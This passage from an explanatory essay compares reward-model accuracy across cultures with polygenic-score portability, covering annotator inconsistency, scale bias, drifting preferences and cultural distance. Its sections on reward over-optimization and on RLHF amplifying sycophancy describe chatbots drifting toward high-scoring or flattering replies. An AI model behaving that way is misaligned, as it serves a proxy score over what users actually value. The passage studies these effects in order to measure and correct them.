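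Such problems are common even in carefully designed surveys. Zercher and colleagues studied three questions about equality, tolerance and nature, using answers from 173,071 people in 15 European countries over six survey rounds. Of the 90 combinations of country and round, only 37 passed a strict test for comparing averages, while 73 passed a looser test that allows small differences in ν and λ. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024) also warn that a difference between countries' average ratings can reflect how people use the scale (*Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*).

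Pairwise comparisons avoid part of this problem. When one person compares two responses, ν cancels out, and a smaller λ shrinks the gap between them without reversing it. But comparisons don't help if the question means different things to different people. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful," which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

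When a user has just lost a job, annotators in one country might pick a list of benefits to claim because their translated instructions suggest that "helpful" means informative, while annotators in another country might pick a sympathetic reply. The reward model would learn this as a cultural difference, even though it came from the translation and users in both countries might want sympathy first.

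In the three-factor model, label errors that are unrelated across populations lower the measured ρ. If the labels' shared utility has a correlation of 0.95 with the real one in each population, a true ρ of 0.9 will be measured as 0.81. ρ² then falls from 0.81 to 0.66, so the loss looks much larger than it is. Errors that both populations share have the opposite effect. If tired annotators in both populations pick the longer response, their labels will agree more than their preferences do, and the loss will look smaller than it is.

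Asking annotators the same question twice reveals inconsistency but not misunderstanding, because an annotator can misread "helpful" the same way both times. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other checks, such as interviewing annotators about how they understood the criteria, or testing whether people from two groups who hold similar attitudes still answer a question differently.

Inconsistent ratings are also a problem. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in which the same person had rated both, and the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of those pairs. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the prompts, because consistent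 raters tended to see more harm. Part of that pattern may come from the scale, since someone who gives almost every prompt 100 will look both strict and consistent.

Random inconsistency lowers c, so it changes relative accuracy only if it is more common in one population than in the other. In PluriHarms, demographic traits barely predicted which annotators were inconsistent, but this may not hold when some annotators work in a second language or from poor translations.

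Reward models' own scores can also violate invariance. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* compares the problem to restaurant reviews, where 3.5 stars is excellent on Tabelog, a Japanese site, but 4.5 is ordinary on Google Maps in the United States. Four reward models scored responses with the same meaning in 23 languages, and the scores tended to be higher in languages with less text online. One Skywork model ranked pairs correctly 93 percent of the time in English and 87 percent in Ukrainian. But with a single cutoff score for both languages, 23 percent of the English responses passed, compared with 67 percent of the Ukrainian ones. The three-factor model uses only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, so it would not detect this problem.

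### When the score becomes the goal

Predicting a person's height from a polygenic score doesn't change their height, but training a chatbot on a reward model changes the responses that people read. Because the training favors the responses that score highest, it can lead to reward over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while the responses' real value to people levels off or falls.

Suppose a chatbot drafts replies to the cousin's wedding invitation. Of its drafts, 89.9 percent are plain, 10 percent are thoughtful and 0.1 percent joke about the couple. The source population values these at 0, 1 and 2. The target population considers a joke about the couple an insult, so it values them at 0, 1 and −2. The reward model has learned the source population's values perfectly. For each request, the chatbot writes several drafts and sends the one with the highest score.

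| Drafts per request | Share of sent replies with a joke | Average value, source population | Average value, target population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 34 | 3.3% | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.10 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1.63 | −0.90 |

Both populations benefit up to about 34 drafts. Beyond that, the target population loses what the source population gains. A test on random pairs of drafts would barely reveal this harm, because only 0.2 percent of the pairs include a joke. Across random pairs ρ is 0.915, so with equal agreement ceilings the relative accuracy would fall to 84 percent, a mild loss by genetic standards.

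Experiments show a similar rise and fall. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, build on a 2023 finding that real reward first grows with the square root of K, the chatbot's distance from its starting point, and later declines. (K is the same kind of distance as the D_KL in Anthropic's training penalty.) They proved that the gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

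where σ is the spread of real reward among responses, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the limit slowly. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37 percent. Aouad and colleagues tested the law over this range, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. The highest real gains from the smaller models closely followed the square root of log M.

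The same large model supplied the labels and graded the results, so the experiment had only one population. Aouad and colleagues conclude that a company can let its chatbot move further from its starting point as its preference data grow. If all the data come from the source population, following that rule would move the chatbot further toward jokes that offend the target population.

Over-optimization can also turn a majority preference into a near-universal behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how far training shifts any behavior. In the simplest case, a share p of responses show the behavior at the start, and those responses all score Δ higher than the rest. Ideal training of strength β, which is 1 divided by the weight on the drift penalty, changes the share to

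$$\frac{p\,e^{\beta\Delta}}{p\,e^{\beta\Delta} + 1 - p}$$

If the chatbot initially writes equal numbers of frank and apologetic notes, and the frank ones score 1.1 higher, their share rises to 75 percent when β is 1, which matches the split among source annotators. When β is 5, their share rises to 99.6 percent, so the 60 percent of the target population who prefer an apologetic note almost never get one.

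Some scoring errors do little harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified language model that wrongly scoring a response has almost no effect if the model hardly ever writes it. An error can even help, because an unfairly low score for a mediocre response can stop training from settling on it. For the same reason that errors on rare responses do little harm, correcting a reward model's scores for religious condolences will change little if the chatbot almost never writes any.

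Accuracy also doesn't fully predict how well a reward model trains a chatbot. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that two reward models with almost any levels of accuracy can improve a chatbot at very different rates. Improvement is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the chatbot usually writes.

Training changes the mix of responses, so both ρ and the tracking factor can fall after researchers measure them. Polygenic scores used only for prediction have no such effect, so the genetic comparison will usually understate the loss.

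### What the language model already knows

A standard polygenic score contains only what its genetic studies found, but a reward model starts from a language model trained on text from many countries. That text may contain evidence of preferences that no annotator expressed, which probably helps explain why English reward models often work in other languages.

Such knowledge would violate the three-factor model's assumption that a reward model's errors are unrelated to the target population's specific preferences. If the scores in the earlier worked case correlated at 0.3 with those preferences, accuracy in the target population would be about 69 percent instead of 64, and the comparison would have greatly overstated the loss.

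Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, looked for such knowledge inside small language models. They recorded the models' internal activity as the models processed chosen and rejected responses, then trained a simple classifier on it to tell the two apart. With 500 labeled pairs from Anthropic's dataset, the classifier was right 57 to 62 percent of the time. When asked directly which response was better, the models did no better than guessing, so their internal activity contained information about preferences that was missing from their answers.

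In a model that had only been pretrained, average activity differed clearly between the chosen and rejected responses in PRISM. After the model was trained as a chatbot, the difference was much smaller or absent. Galatolo and Beloucif take this as a sign that such training erases preferences outside the mainstream. But PRISM's responses came from 21 language models of varying quality, so the original difference might reflect qualities that people everywhere like.

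Pretraining can also bias a reward model. Christian and colleagues compared original Llama and Gemma chatbots of different sizes and found that Llama leaned toward "Freedom" and Gemma toward "Love". This gap generally grew with model size, so larger models aren't necessarily more neutral starting points for reward models.

A model can also predict what most people in a country would choose without predicting how much they disagree. In the five-country study by Borah and colleagues, language models could match the majority's choices about local customs, but the correlation between their uncertainty and people's was at most 0.24. A reward model that inherits this weakness could rank responses correctly for a country and still greatly exaggerate the gaps between them.

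### Changing preferences and competing distances

A person's genome stays almost the same for life, and allele frequencies in a large population barely change in a decade. Preferences can change much faster. The reward model that Ryan and colleagues tested matched Americans' 2017 ranking of countries better than their 2023 ranking. Changing preferences might explain this, but with only 21 countries, the difference could be due to chance.

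In the three-factor model, the same population at a later date can count as a new target. If this year's shared preferences have a correlation of 0.9 with those of five years from now, relative accuracy will fall to 81 percent even if nothing else changes. A portability figure for a reward model therefore needs a date, and an old figure will understate the loss if the two populations' preferences have since diverged.

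Measuring such change is hard because people are inconsistent even over a few days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. They favored the same response 73.9 percent of the time if they had first called it much better, but 58.6 percent if they had called it slightly better. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but a study of change over years would need a short-term retest like this as a baseline.

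Using AI could also change what people want from it. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that preferences may partly depend on the system meant to measure them. Suppose that 40 percent of a population prefers frank notes, and that a chatbot writes only frank ones because its reward model favors them. If a tenth of the remaining people come to prefer frank notes each year, 65 percent will prefer them after five years. The reward model's accuracy on this choice will have risen from 40 to 65 percent, even though the model hasn't improved. Genetic prediction has no close equivalent, since a person's height doesn't change in response to a polygenic score.

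Genetics also has a better-founded measure of distance. Wang, Lin and colleagues note that, under certain assumptions about evolution and environment, F_ST should perfectly predict how accuracy varies with ancestry. Their simpler measure of genetic distance correlated with F_ST at more than 0.98, so the choice between the two matters little.

Cultural distance can be measured on several scales, and there is no comparable theory for choosing among them. Borah and colleagues mention one scale that runs from individualism to collectivism and another that runs from "tight" cultures, which tolerate little deviation from their norms, to "loose" ones. The World Values Survey has two other dimensions, and cultural F_ST combines many questions into one number. Two countries can be close on one scale and far apart on another, so a forecast of ρ based on any one scale could be too high or too low.

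### Why the method still works

Because of these differences, figures from genetics cannot be applied to reward models. The comparison is useful mainly for its method, which is to find the highest accuracy possible in each population, express results in common units, and measure each cause of lost accuracy separately.

Suppose a reward model is 60 percent accurate in two countries, with an agreement ceiling of 62 percent in the first and 80 percent in the second. By the conversion formula, it achieves 70 percent of the possible R² in the first country and only 15 percent in the second. More local data could therefore help a lot in the second country, while in the first the company would gain more by learning about individual users. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to choose different remedies for the two countries.

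This reasoning allows for populations that want different things, because real disagreement has its own factor, ρ. It also allows for imperfect measurement. Geneticists have similar trouble with R², which Wang, Lin and colleagues say isn't comparable across datasets, partly because it depends on how much the predictor varies in each one. Geneticists still learned a good deal by measuring linkage, allele frequencies and heritability separately. Reward model researchers can retest annotators to estimate inconsistency, and vary a question's wording to estimate how much of a difference comes from the question.

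Over-optimization is the hardest case for the method, because a factor measured before training may no longer hold afterward. The remedy is to measure it again on the trained chatbot's responses. In the wedding example with 1,000 drafts per request, nearly every reply the chatbot sends is either thoughtful or a joke about the couple. The source population prefers the joke, and the target population prefers the thoughtful reply. On these replies ρ is −1 rather than 0.915, and a few dozen comparisons by people in the target population would reveal the reversal.
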